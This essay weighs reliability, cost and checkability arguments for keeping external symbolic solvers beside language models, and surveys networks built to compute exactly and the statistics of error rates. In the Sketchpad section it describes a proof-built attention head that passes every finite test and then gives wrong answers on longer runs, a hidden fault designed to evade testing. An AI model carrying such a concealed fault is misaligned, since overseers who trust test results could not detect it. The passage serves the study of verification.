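# Reliability, cost and auditability arguments for keeping external symbolic solvers

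## What external solvers are and what the argument claims

A symbolic solver is a computer program that takes a problem in a formal language and works out an exact answer by a known algorithm. Calculators and computer algebra systems are familiar examples. A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often connect the two. The model handles the user's ordinary language, passes any sum, logic puzzle or timetable in a question to a solver, and uses the result. The solver is *external* because it runs outside the network.

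The original motive for this arrangement was that language models were bad at exact work. In *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol*, Szeider (2025) offers solvers as the remedy for the models' "fundamental limitations in formal logical reasoning". That motive weakens as models improve, and some researchers have begun to build networks that carry out exact computations themselves. Another argument is that external solvers are preferable even if networks can do the work, because solvers make almost no errors, use less energy and money, and give answers that another program can check.

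### The main kinds of solver

A calculator given 4,817 × 236 returns 1,136,812. It applies the same procedure to every pair of numbers, so a pair that nobody has typed before is no harder than a common one.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes statements that can each be true or false and looks for an assignment of truth values that meets every condition in a list. Microsoft Research's *Z3 API in Python*, a beginner's guide to the solver Z3, has a small example with three conditions: p implies q; r is the opposite of q; and either p is false or r is true. If p were true, q would have to be true, r would then be false, and the last condition would fail. So p has to be false, and the solver returns an assignment that meets all three conditions, with the verdict "sat". If p is also required to be true, the verdict becomes "unsat", meaning that no such assignment exists. Modern SAT solvers routinely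 handle formulas with millions of variables, according to Szeider (2026) in *Neurosymbolic AI*.

SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) extend the same idea to numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025) compare them to calculators, though much more powerful, and begin with a school puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The user enters two equations, a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, and the solver returns a = 18, b = 14. An exercise changes the 22 years to 20. Bob would then have to be 13⅓, but the puzzle asks for whole numbers, so the solver returns "unsat".

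A planner takes a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with the conditions and effects of each, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Suppose block A sits on block B, the goal is to have B on A, and a robot hand can hold one block at a time. The plan is to lift A, put it on the table, lift B, and put it on A.

Proof assistants differ a little from other solvers because a person or a model usually supplies the proof and the program checks it. For example, trying every pair of natural numbers to show that a + b = b + a would never finish, but a short proof by induction covers every case. In the proof assistant Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each step of such a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Someone must first write the statement in Lean's language. *Moxia* (2026), which presents a system for mathematical questions,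 identifies this translation as the bottleneck for anyone who starts from plain English.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model can only produce text, so it uses tool calls to run other programs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a program and its inputs, and the software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the updated text. Szeider's MCP Solver does this for four kinds of solver: SAT, a variant of SAT that optimises, the SMT solver Z3, and MiniZinc, a language for scheduling and similar constraint problems. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for tool calls that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer who wraps a solver once in this standard can connect it to any compatible model.

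Szeider's tutorial follows a real session. The user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model has six tools. Four add, replace, delete or display numbered items of the formal problem, one clears everything, and `solve_model` runs the solver with a time limit. The model builds the problem piece by piece. One item declares the tour as a list of nine numbers, another (`alldifferent`) prevents visiting a capital twice, a third fixes Vienna as the start, and the last sets the goal of minimizing the total distance. After each addition, the server checks the new piece for grammar and consistency. If a line is garbled, the server returns a precise error message and the model corrects the line.

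The model then calls `solve_model`. The solver returns a solution of length 1564, marked as optimal, with the stops in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 7, 4, 2. The model turns the numbers back into names and gives the user a 1564 km route from Vienna through Eisenstadt, Graz, Klagenfurt, Innsbruck, Bregenz, Salzburg, Linz and St. Pölten back to Vienna.

The exact algorithm covered only the middle of that exchange. A language model wrote the constraints, and could have left one out, and a language model read the answer back. Szeider therefore adds a review. The model has to check any solution against the user's original wording. If the solver found none, the model has to check that the user really asked for every constraint in the encoding. The software that comes with the system gives this job to a separate agent, which sees the problem, the encoding and the solution but not the conversation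 that led to them. By default this agent uses the same language model, so the review can catch mistakes but can't guarantee that none remain.

One detail of the 2025 description is now out of date. The protocol then kept a session open, and the server stored information from earlier calls. The protocol dropped sessions on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server that builds up a problem over several calls now has to issue an identifier, which the model passes back each time.

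### Soundness, completeness and silent errors

A solver is *sound* if every answer it gives is correct for the problem it received. It is *complete* if it finds an answer whenever one exists. A solver can be sound without being complete. An example in the Z3 guide is the problem of finding a real number x with 2ˣ = 3. A solution exists, about 1.585, but Z3 returns "unknown" rather than "sat" or "unsat". This leaves the problem unsolved but doesn't give the user a wrong answer.

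*Silent errors*, wrong answers that look exactly like right ones, are the greater danger to users. *Moxia* treats them as the worst failure in mathematical reasoning and observes that someone calling a language model over the internet cannot distinguish a confident wrong answer from a confident right one. Tool calls can fail too, but many of their failures are reported. The Model Context Protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), defines two kinds of error message: one for a malformed request or an unknown tool, and one for a tool that ran into a problem, such as a departure date in the past. In both cases the calling software can detect that it has no answer.

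Soundness guarantees a correct answer only for the problem the solver received, which may differ from the one the user meant. In the older version of Python that the Z3 guide uses, typing `x + 1/3` gives Z3 the expression x + 0, because Python first rounds the fraction down. Z3 then reasons correctly about the wrong expression. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which proposes controls on what a model may pass to a solver, distinguishes two possible sources of wrong answers, invented reasoning and valid reasoning from unsupported premises, and soundness excludes only the first.

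Some solvers also produce a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple program, the *checker*, confirm the answer without trusting the solver. The solution to the ages puzzle is its own certificate, since anyone can put 18 and 14 into the two equations. "Unsat" is harder to confirm because there are no values to put in. Heule and Biere explain in *Satisfiability Solvers* that this answer needs a proof.

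### Three places where a computation can happen

When asked for 3 + 5, a language model may produce "8" as its next token. The whole computation then happens in one pass through the weights, and its only trace is a large set of intermediate numbers inside the network.

The model may also reach the answer by writing out intermediate steps. Most current models do this in ordinary language, in what is called a *chain of thought*. In a stricter version from the company Percepta, reported in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the network's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language. To compute 3 + 5, the network writes a four-line program and then executes it itself, writing out each step as tokens (put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, output 8).

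The model can also write a one-line Python command and stop. An interpreter runs the command, the surrounding software inserts the 8 into the text, and the model continues. This is the only case where an outside program computes the result. The other two are *absorbed computation*, exact work that the network does itself, though they differ in how much they leave to inspect.

### The argument as a conditional

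The argument for keeping external solvers is that even if a network can compute exactly, there are still reasons to call an outside program. Showing that some network multiplies perfectly or solves every Sudoku does not refute this argument, because the argument already assumes that ability. A refutation would have to show that the remaining reasons for calling an outside program also fail.

How much is conceded depends on what "can" means. On a weak reading, the weights contain a correct procedure but the network does not always use it. It may miscopy a digit, or produce a familiar-looking answer without running the procedure. A general-purpose chatbot that learned arithmetic from text fits this reading. On a strong reading, the network is right every time. Tzamos claims something close to this for the Percepta design, where a correct program guarantees a correct execution. The strong reading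 assumes reliability, so only the arguments about cost and checking remain. On the weak reading, all the arguments remain open. The disagreement about reliability is mostly about which reading describes the systems people will use.

There are three arguments for keeping external solvers. *Reliability* is the claim that a solver gives fewer wrong answers, especially wrong answers with no sign of error. *Cost* is the claim that it needs less energy, time and money per answer. *Checkability* is the claim that someone who trusts neither the network nor the solver can still confirm the result. Each claim can be false while another is true, though people tend to conflate them because a tool like a calculator is accurate, cheap and easy to verify.

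A solver can make answers easier to check even when it doesn't make them more reliable. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), on scheduling and assignment problems, concedes that a good chain of thought is hard to beat on accuracy, and argues that the distinctive benefit of a solver is that it can certify that an answer is optimal or that no answer exists. A symbolic system can also be reliable but hard to check. *Moxia* gives the example of Wolfram Alpha, a commercial question-answering service built on powerful symbolic programs, whose derivations outsiders cannot inspect. Its answers may be cheap and correct, but users have to take them on trust.

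Including a solver in a system does not ensure that the solver does the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to write programs in the logic language Prolog. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to reason in ordinary language and use Prolog only for the final calculation. An auditor who read the Prolog program would find a correct calculation but almost none of the reasoning for choosing it.

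The cost argument does not apply to every problem. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) restricts its case for solvers to problems with explicit constraints, where the solver's search can replace repeated attempts by the model. If a small model already gets the answer right in one attempt, calling a solver only adds overhead. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) criticises current systems for calling tools indiscriminately, including for questions the model could have answered directly. A bank or hospital might still call the solver in such cases because it needs a certificate, but not to reduce costs.

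### The case for doing without

Simplicity is probably the best argument against external solvers. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, describe the self-contained model, which reasons in its own tokens and calls nothing, as the dominant approach in industry. It applies to almost any question and is easy to deploy. They acknowledge that a solver adds an extra engine and a strict interface between English and logic. For each of three of the MCP Solver's four solvers, the model must first read 3,000 to 4,000 words of instructions, and each session offers only one solver because instructions for all four would be long and confusing. Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues, in *OccamLLM*, object that having a model generate code for its arithmetic makes it slower and less safe, and Szeider has to run model-written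 Python under restrictions for security reasons.

Another objection to external solvers is that they make training harder. Developers train a neural network by measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works when the error signal can pass back through the whole computation, but a conventional solver blocks it. Z3, for example, provides no way to calculate what slight change in its inner workings would have made the answer a little better. A computation inside the network could in principle learn together with everything around it. The objection has force, but a model can learn to use a solver without a gradient that passes through it. Mellgren and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt, and the score can come from running the outside program. This signal is cruder than a gradient,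 and it improves only the model, not Prolog itself.

The historical argument is that learned methods have often displaced hand-built ones. Speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation once relied on expert-written rules and now use networks trained on data. This pattern may not extend to solvers. The displaced rules approximated things nobody could define exactly, such as what a cat looks like. Long multiplication is already exact, so more data will not improve on it. Game-playing programs are a mixed precedent, since AlphaZero taught itself to judge positions in chess and Go but kept a hand-written search procedure around the network.

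Tzamos also objects on principle: a model that hands its computation to a tool still cannot compute, just as people who build an aeroplane have not learned to fly. That is true, but it matters mainly to someone who wants to know what the model itself can do; someone who only needs the answer can use the tool. Tzamos's other objection, which bears directly on the case for solvers, is that tool use is opaque because the model receives its answer from a black box, whereas a network that executes a program in its own tokens displays every step. This is a fair criticism of a tool that returns only a number, but it has much less force against a solver that returns a certificate. An execution trace can also run to millions of steps, too many for a person to read, so checking one would require another program.

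## How exact computation can be put inside a network

Advocates of external solvers accept that networks can compute exactly, and by late 2026 several researchers had built networks that do. Some calculated the weights directly so that the network follows a chosen algorithm. Another approach is to train a network on a set of cases small enough to test every one.

### Calculating weights instead of training them

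Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention fetches information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part does arithmetic on it. Training normally sets the weights of both parts, but a programmer can also calculate them by hand and write them in.

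A feed-forward part can act as a logic gate. Its basic operation, relu, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give a formula for a switch that comes on when a whole number z reaches a threshold θ:

relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

Suppose z is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and θ is 2. If both inputs are 1, the formula gives relu(1) − relu(0) = 1. If only one is 1, it gives relu(0) − relu(−1) = 0. This switch computes "and". With enough switches, a programmer can build an adder or even a processor. Chawla and Dhiman cite one such project, Qwenputer, which added a complete 32-bit processor to a chat model as extra layers.

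Rounding is the main obstacle. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent every whole number from −256 to 256 but not 257. A sum outside that range may round to a neighbouring number without warning. To embed a small story generator in a larger chat model, Chawla and Dhiman trained the generator under restrictions that kept every sum in range. In their tests, the embedded copy matched the original's output character for character. The copy is exact only in the sense that it is faithful to the original, which predicted text less well than the small story model they compared it with.

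The idea of using a transformer as a general computer is a few years older. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues put both the program's instructions and its memory in the input. A fixed number of layers carries out one step of the program, and a loop feeds the output back in for the next step. *Loom* (2026), a later design of the same kind, cites a transformer that executes only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. Programs built from this instruction can compute anything a computer can, but they tend to be very long. Tzamos makes the same complaint about older proofs that transformers can simulate any computer, because a simple operation on a real machine often becomes many steps in the simulation.

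### Percepta's interpreter

Percepta's transformer imitates a more practical machine, the WebAssembly interpreter from the 3 + 5 example. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describe the transformer as running arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

A conventional computer overwrites its memory, but a transformer can only add to what it has already written. Tzamos compares this to a notebook whose lines are permanent. To find the current value of a variable, the network must look back to the line that last set it. Each attention head (one of several lookups that a layer makes in parallel) can do one such search.

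In ordinary attention, every earlier token has a list of numbers called a key, and the current token has a list called a query. The better a key matches the query, the more the head takes from that token. Percepta's heads use keys of only two numbers and take the best match alone. In the version that later rebuilds use, the key for address j is (2j, −j²) and the query for address i is (i, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives the score:

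2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. If the network is looking up address 3, then addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the head picks address 3.

The network also needs running totals. WebAssembly keeps its working numbers on a stack, a pile where only the top items can be reached, so the interpreter has to track the stack's height. Each token records the change in height that it caused. If every key is the same, a head averages these changes over all earlier tokens, and multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives the height. Pushing 3 and then 5 onto an empty stack adds 1 each time, so the height is 2. The add instruction then removes two numbers and puts back one, a change of −1, which leaves a height of 1.

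To execute an addition, the network finds the current instruction, uses the running total to find the top of the stack, fetches the two numbers there, and adds them in a feed-forward part. The rest of the feed-forward part must not affect the result. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, an independent implementation of the same idea, ensures this by multiplying each operation's output by a gate, a number that is zero unless the current instruction calls for that operation. It multiplies two numbers with the same mechanism, using one of them as the gate.

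Two-number keys also reduce the computation needed to run long programs. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the millionth step needs about a million comparisons. A two-number key can be treated as a point on a plane, where the best match for a query is the point farthest in the query's direction. That point must lie on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the set of points, and a search along the hull can discard a large share of the candidates at every comparison. The work per step then grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier tokens. If each round halves the candidates, a million are reduced to one in about 20 rounds.

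The network has seven layers and 18 heads per layer, and represents each token with 36 numbers. Tzamos reports that the network ran a compiled Sudoku solver and solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala.

Percepta's post came without code or weights, so outsiders could test the design only by rebuilding it. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how a software architect with no background in machine learning had an AI system do this in a day and a half. The first complete version had 12 instructions and 964 calculated weights. It ran programs with loops and branches, such as Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, and its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. The fast lookup also worked, with a 35-fold speed-up at 50,000 entries, though the architect credits the simple shape of the score function,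 which rises to one peak and then falls, more than the convex hull. According to oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, the project has since grown to 55 instructions and can compile programs from C.

The same project also tried training a network to do the job instead of calculating its weights. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but never learned to add them reliably, producing at best 39 perfect traces out of 50. The problem disappeared when the project went back to calculated weights. A transformer can therefore hold an exact procedure that the usual training does not produce.

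*WASM Interpreter Transformer* is a weaker confirmation. It passed all 50 of its test programs, with 19 operations, but a conventional analysis pass must first work out where each variable was last set and which memory addresses correspond, and supply this alongside the tokens. The network does the arithmetic, but other software does some of the lookup. Both rebuilds support the method, but neither tested Percepta's own weights, so the Sudoku result still depends on the company's account.

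### Arithmetic circuits in a pretrained chat model

Percepta's network runs programs but can't hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added arithmetic to two models that can converse, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah used no training examples; a compiler calculated the new weights from each model's structure and the way it splits text into tokens.

The compiler first widens the list of numbers that passes between layers, from 2,560 to 3,700 in Granite. The new entries carry the circuit's values, and the original weights don't read from them. When the text contains a sum such as 482 + 917 =, Granite's first 11 layers carry the digits and signs to the end of the sum. The next 19 layers compute the result, and the last 10 raise the scores of the tokens that spell it out. The circuit then stops affecting the scores, and the model continues its sentence.

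A transformer rescales its numbers before each part of a layer, a step called normalisation. The scale varies more than 250-fold from token to token, so a 0.7 reaching a circuit could stand for a 7 or something else. Sah solves this by sending a known reference value along with each digit. If normalisation turns a 7 and a reference of 1 into 0.7 and 0.1, the ratio is still 7. When he replaced this method with a version calibrated to a single scale, accuracy fell to 8.3% in Granite and 20.0% in Qwen.

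He tested the circuits on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Granite's circuit was correct on 99.17% and Qwen's on 100%. Granite's also reached 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave accuracies of 42.2% and 61.7%. An ordinary Python program, called from outside the model, got every problem right.

These figures count only the tokens written while the circuit is active, but a user sees the whole answer. After the circuit writes a correct 1399, the model may add another digit, giving 13990, or continue into a decimal. In Granite, the first whole number in the output was correct on 97.08% of problems, but only 90.75% passed a stricter test that also ruled out decimals. On sums with no surrounding sentence, the strict figure was 87.0%. Qwen did much better, at 99.50% overall. So the circuit can compute exactly while the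 system around it gives the wrong answer, which the weak reading of "can" allows.

An earlier Granite version failed in a related way. It wrote answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally reads numbers in chunks of up to three digits. On a set of 60 school word problems, the score fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. In 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct but the model misread the digits. Writing the results in the usual chunks fixed this.

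The circuits also cover only a narrow range. Numbers can't exceed 999,999 in the reference version, and there is no division. For multiplication, Sah adds the powers of ten of the two leading digits and allows a total of at most 5. The calculator example 4,817 × 236 is within this limit (3 + 2 = 5), but 4,817 × 2,360 exceeds it (3 + 3 = 6). Outside the range, the circuit does nothing and the original model answers on its own. The original models scored 15.67% and 47.33% on the six-digit test, and users can't tell from the text that the circuit wasn't used.

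Sah's mathematical guarantee also depends on the number format. The circuit decides whether to carry by comparing a total with a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, so an error below 0.5 can't change the decision. He proves that in 32-bit arithmetic the error stays below 0.15 for totals up to 81. In bfloat16 the worst-case bound is 1.43, which is too large to guarantee the right decision, so only testing supports the good results in that format. Compressing the circuit's weights to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory, breaks the arithmetic completely, so Sah keeps the circuit in a separate high-precision part even when he compresses the rest of the model.

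### Sketchpad: checking every case

A test of 1,200 sums leaves nearly all possible sums untested. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, found a way to make the list of cases finite. He trained a model of 0.8 billion weights, which can read both images and text, to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a picture of a grid. At each step a conventional program, the runtime, shows the model only three cells and the name of an operation. The model gives the result of that step, and the runtime writes it on the sheet. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps.

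To add 58 and 67, for example, the runtime first gives the model the units column, which contains an empty carry cell, an 8 and a 7. The model outputs 15. The runtime writes 5 under the column and puts the 1 at the top of the next column, which then contains 1, 5 and 6. The model outputs 12, so the runtime writes 2 and carries 1 again. The third column has a 1 and two blanks, and the model outputs 1. The fourth is blank, and the model outputs a halt symbol, leaving 125 on the sheet.

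The carry cell is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 1,000 steps, but every step uses one of the same 242 views. Multiplication adds another 1,553 views, and subtraction and division together add 651, for a total of 2,446. The original model got only 12 right, all of which required just copying a digit. After training, the model got all 2,446 right and then solved all 220 longer problems on which Mohsenvand compared it with other models.

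#### Why 2,446 checks cover every length

Mohsenvand proved in the proof assistant Lean that the complete check is enough. His Theorem 1 states that the model's runs match the correct runs at every step, whatever their length, if and only if the model gives the table's correct answer for every view that a correct run can reach.

The useful direction follows by induction on the number of steps. The model's run and the correct run start from the same sheet. If the sheets match after some number of steps, the runtime shows the same view in both runs, the model gives the answer in the table, and the runtime writes the same thing on both sheets, so they also match after the next step. The sheets therefore match after every step, however long the number is.

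Two assumptions remain outside the network. The runtime must never show a view that is missing from the table, and the pencil-and-paper procedures must themselves be correct. Mohsenvand did not prove either in Lean for the actual layouts, but the runtime checks the first at each step, and the procedures are classical.

Division shows how much the procedures contribute, because the model computes every digit but the runtime determines how the digits are used. To divide 4,100 by 59, the runtime needs the first digit of the answer, which is the number of times 59 goes into 410. It gives the model only the leading digits, 4, 1 and 5, and the model estimates 41 ÷ 5, or 8 after rounding down. But 8 × 59 = 472 is too large, so subtracting it from 410 ends with a borrow. The runtime then has the model lower the estimate to 7, which is still too large (413), and then to 6. A standard theorem guarantees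 that the estimate is never too low and at most 2 too high if the divisor starts with a 5 or more. For other divisors, the runtime first scales both numbers up.

#### Why the model must not see its earlier steps

A chain of thought works differently, because each new step can depend on everything the model has already written. Mohsenvand's Theorem 2 shows that, in that case, no finite set of tests can establish that the model is always right. For any such set, the proof constructs a model that passes every test and fails later.

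The model starts with a correct lookup table, in which the right answer leads by a score of R. It also has an attention head that adds a small amount to the score of a wrong answer:

4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, k is how many of them are inputs to the computation, and c is a constant the designer can choose. If the longest test has M tokens, the designer sets eᶜ to 3M + 5. Within the tests, k and n are at most M, so the amount added is at most 4RM / (4M + 5), which is less than R, and the model passes. On some longer runs the amount exceeds R and the model gives the wrong answer. Mohsenvand built examples that pass every test up to 4, 8 or 16 steps and fail at the next step.

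A model with this fault can have the same test scores as a model without it, and this result holds whether or not real chatbots contain such a head. The result does not rule out proofs that use knowledge of the weights. Percepta's interpreter reads its own earlier steps, so testing alone could not certify it, but someone with the weights could try to prove that each lookup and each instruction always works. Outsiders can't do this for the original because Percepta did not publish the weights with its post.

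#### What the margin protects against

The same network can give slightly different scores on different hardware, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Mohsenvand therefore measured the margin for each view, which is the correct token's lead over the next-highest score. The smallest margin on his laptop was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry. If every score changes by less than 1.51, that margin shrinks by less than 3.02, so the correct token still has the highest score.

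When Mohsenvand ran several views together in a batch, scores changed by up to 1.09, which is safely within the limit. But compressing an earlier version of the model to 4 bits moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, making correct answers wrong. The certificate therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular machine. A new graphics processor requires the full check again, although by default the software repeats it only for the tenth of the views with the smallest margins. A large margin also doesn't protect against someone typing the wrong sum into the sheet.

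### Networks written from a specification

Language models can also write the weights of small networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested this on games and found that, given a description of a task, the models tend to devise a set of rules and turn them into on/off switches. In those tests, the ordinary programs each model wrote scored higher than its networks.

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a network can be proved exact. A language model received a plain description of each task, such as finding the day of the week or checking a card number, and wrote a Python program that set every weight without using training data. Of 15 networks, 12 were exact on every input in a stated range. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by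 one day. Of the other three, a tax network was approximately right, with errors of up to $1.90, and two had tasks with no single exact answer.

The researchers tested some networks on every possible input. A small arithmetic unit with five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, for example, has 327,680 cases. Testing every input counts as a proof only if the network will give the same results on another machine, where the additions may happen in a different order. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if the weights and inputs are whole numbers or short binary fractions, and the sums stay within that limit in the appropriate units, no rounding happens, whatever the order of the additions.

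Other ranges are far too large to test in full. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers, but the checksum network treats many partial numbers alike, so the researchers needed to follow only 145 distinct states. For the shortest-path network they used induction, much as Mohsenvand did. This network finds the distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph, and it works on graphs of any size as long as the distances are at most 4,096. For any longer distance it outputs 4,096. As the researchers predicted, on a chain of links of length 5 it first failed at the 820th link, where the true distance is 4,100.

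The limit of 4,096 is easy to recognise in the output, but other networks fail silently outside their range. The calendar network returns some weekday for 31 February. The chemistry network returns zero hydrogens for an atom with too many bonds, which is also the right answer for many real atoms. A conventional program could make the same mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend the usual remedy of a simple check before the network runs, such as confirming that the date exists. The caller has to supply that check and avoid faster low-precision arithmetic, which invalidates the certificates.

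### How much of the solver has moved

All of these designs use existing algorithms. They differ in how much of the algorithm is in the weights and how much conventional code still runs alongside the network.

| Design | What the network contains | What conventional code still does |
|---|---|---|
| Tzamos | An interpreter; the program itself arrives as tokens | Compiles the program, repeats the network for each token, and searches the attention keys |
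| Sah | Circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying | Repeats the network for each token, as with any language model |
| Mohsenvand | Tables of single-digit steps | Lays out the sheet, chooses each view, writes the results, and runs the outer loop of division |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | One rule per network | Encodes the input, rejects bad input, and for graphs sets the number of rounds |

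Percepta's Sudoku solver is the clearest example of a solver in another format. Someone wrote an ordinary program, a compiler translated it into WebAssembly, and the network executed it. A mistake in the program would give the same wrong answer inside the network as outside, so the network can match the solver's reliability but not exceed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that for a standalone rule, the program itself is simpler than their networks. They see a use for certified networks where the hardware accepts only networks, or where one model has to mix learned and exact parts.

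Sah's circuits rely least on outside code, since the model needs no separate program to decide when to calculate or to run the steps, but they are also the most limited calculator of the group. Mohsenvand's model handles numbers of any length, but only because the runtime does everything except the single-digit work. Its computation still counts as absorbed in the sense that no outside program computes a digit of the result, though a table with 2,446 rows could replace the network without changing any answer. Mohsenvand made a similar substitution when he tested a chat version of the model on word problems, using conventional integer arithmetic instead of the network because Theorem 1 guarantees the same results.

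The austegard.com rebuild suggests that the choice between a compiled network and an ordinary WebAssembly program probably depends on whether the error signal used in training has to pass through the computation. Percepta's lookup makes this difficult because a head that takes only the best match gives no signal about whether a slightly different address would have been better. Tzamos proposes blending the few best matches instead, which passes a signal but also mixes in wrong values. With the scores of 8, 9 and 8 from the earlier example, the standard blending formula would give the correct address only about 58% of the weight. Scaling up the scores brings that close to 100% but weakens the signal again.

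## Error rates: measured accuracy and guaranteed correctness

On the weak reading of "can", the case for a solver depends partly on how often the network fails to follow its own procedure. Developers usually estimate this by giving a model a sample of problems and counting the wrong answers. Confidence in a solver comes instead from a proof that its method works for every input. For example, a mathematician can prove that long multiplication always gives the right product without multiplying any particular numbers. Even with such a proof, bugs, hardware faults or a badly translated question can still lead to a wrong result.

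Testing only a sample of cases can miss rare errors. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested every case up to a given size. Without tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. If this were the only error among the 16,129 pairs of numbers up to 127, a random sample of 220 pairs would miss it more than 98% of the time.

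Two models with the same accuracy can also start making errors at different problem sizes. The 32- and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but the 32-billion-weight version made its first error at size 34 and the larger one at 43. The size at which errors begin also depends on how the prompt is worded. A smaller Qwen model made no errors up to size 15 with one prompt and failed at 13 with another.

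### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model answers all n random problems correctly. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest error rate not ruled out is about 3/n.

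By the rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. For a language model, 220 correct answers out of 220 still allow an error rate of up to about 1.4%. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without an error, or 95 years at one per second. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion trials.

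The bound applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. A clean record on ten-digit sums is little evidence of accuracy on thousand-digit sums. The bound also gives no protection against someone who finds a failing input and submits it repeatedly.

### How errors add up over many steps

If a model makes an error at each step with probability e, and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that gets 99.99% of its steps right would complete about 37% of 10,000-step tasks without a mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

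Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the longest task a model can finish with probability s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps, 0.1% allows 693, and 0.01% allows 6,931. They take this as good news, since a gain in accuracy that looks tiny on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long. But a program trace like Percepta's can run to a million steps, and at an error rate of 0.01% an error-free run of that length would essentially never happen.

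The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that nobody corrects them. If errors are correlated, more runs can finish without any. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors. The average error rate per step is still 0.0001, but 99.99% of runs are error-free instead of 37%.

An error rate that rises during a task makes a correct result less likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by assigning numbers to a set of five-letter words and having models keep a running total as words came up. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake was below 50%. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Even with a perfect record, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and its accuracy fell further as they added wrong totals. Models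 that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

If a check catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate in the 10,000-step example falls to 0.00001 and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks one action at a time, correct themselves much less reliably. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

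### Current models without tools

In October 2026, Mohsenvand compared his grid-based model with ten other language models on 220 problems. He fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance. The problems were 20 sums at each of five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths from 2 to 20 digits. The other models had no tools, and most had 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer. His model solved all 220 problems.

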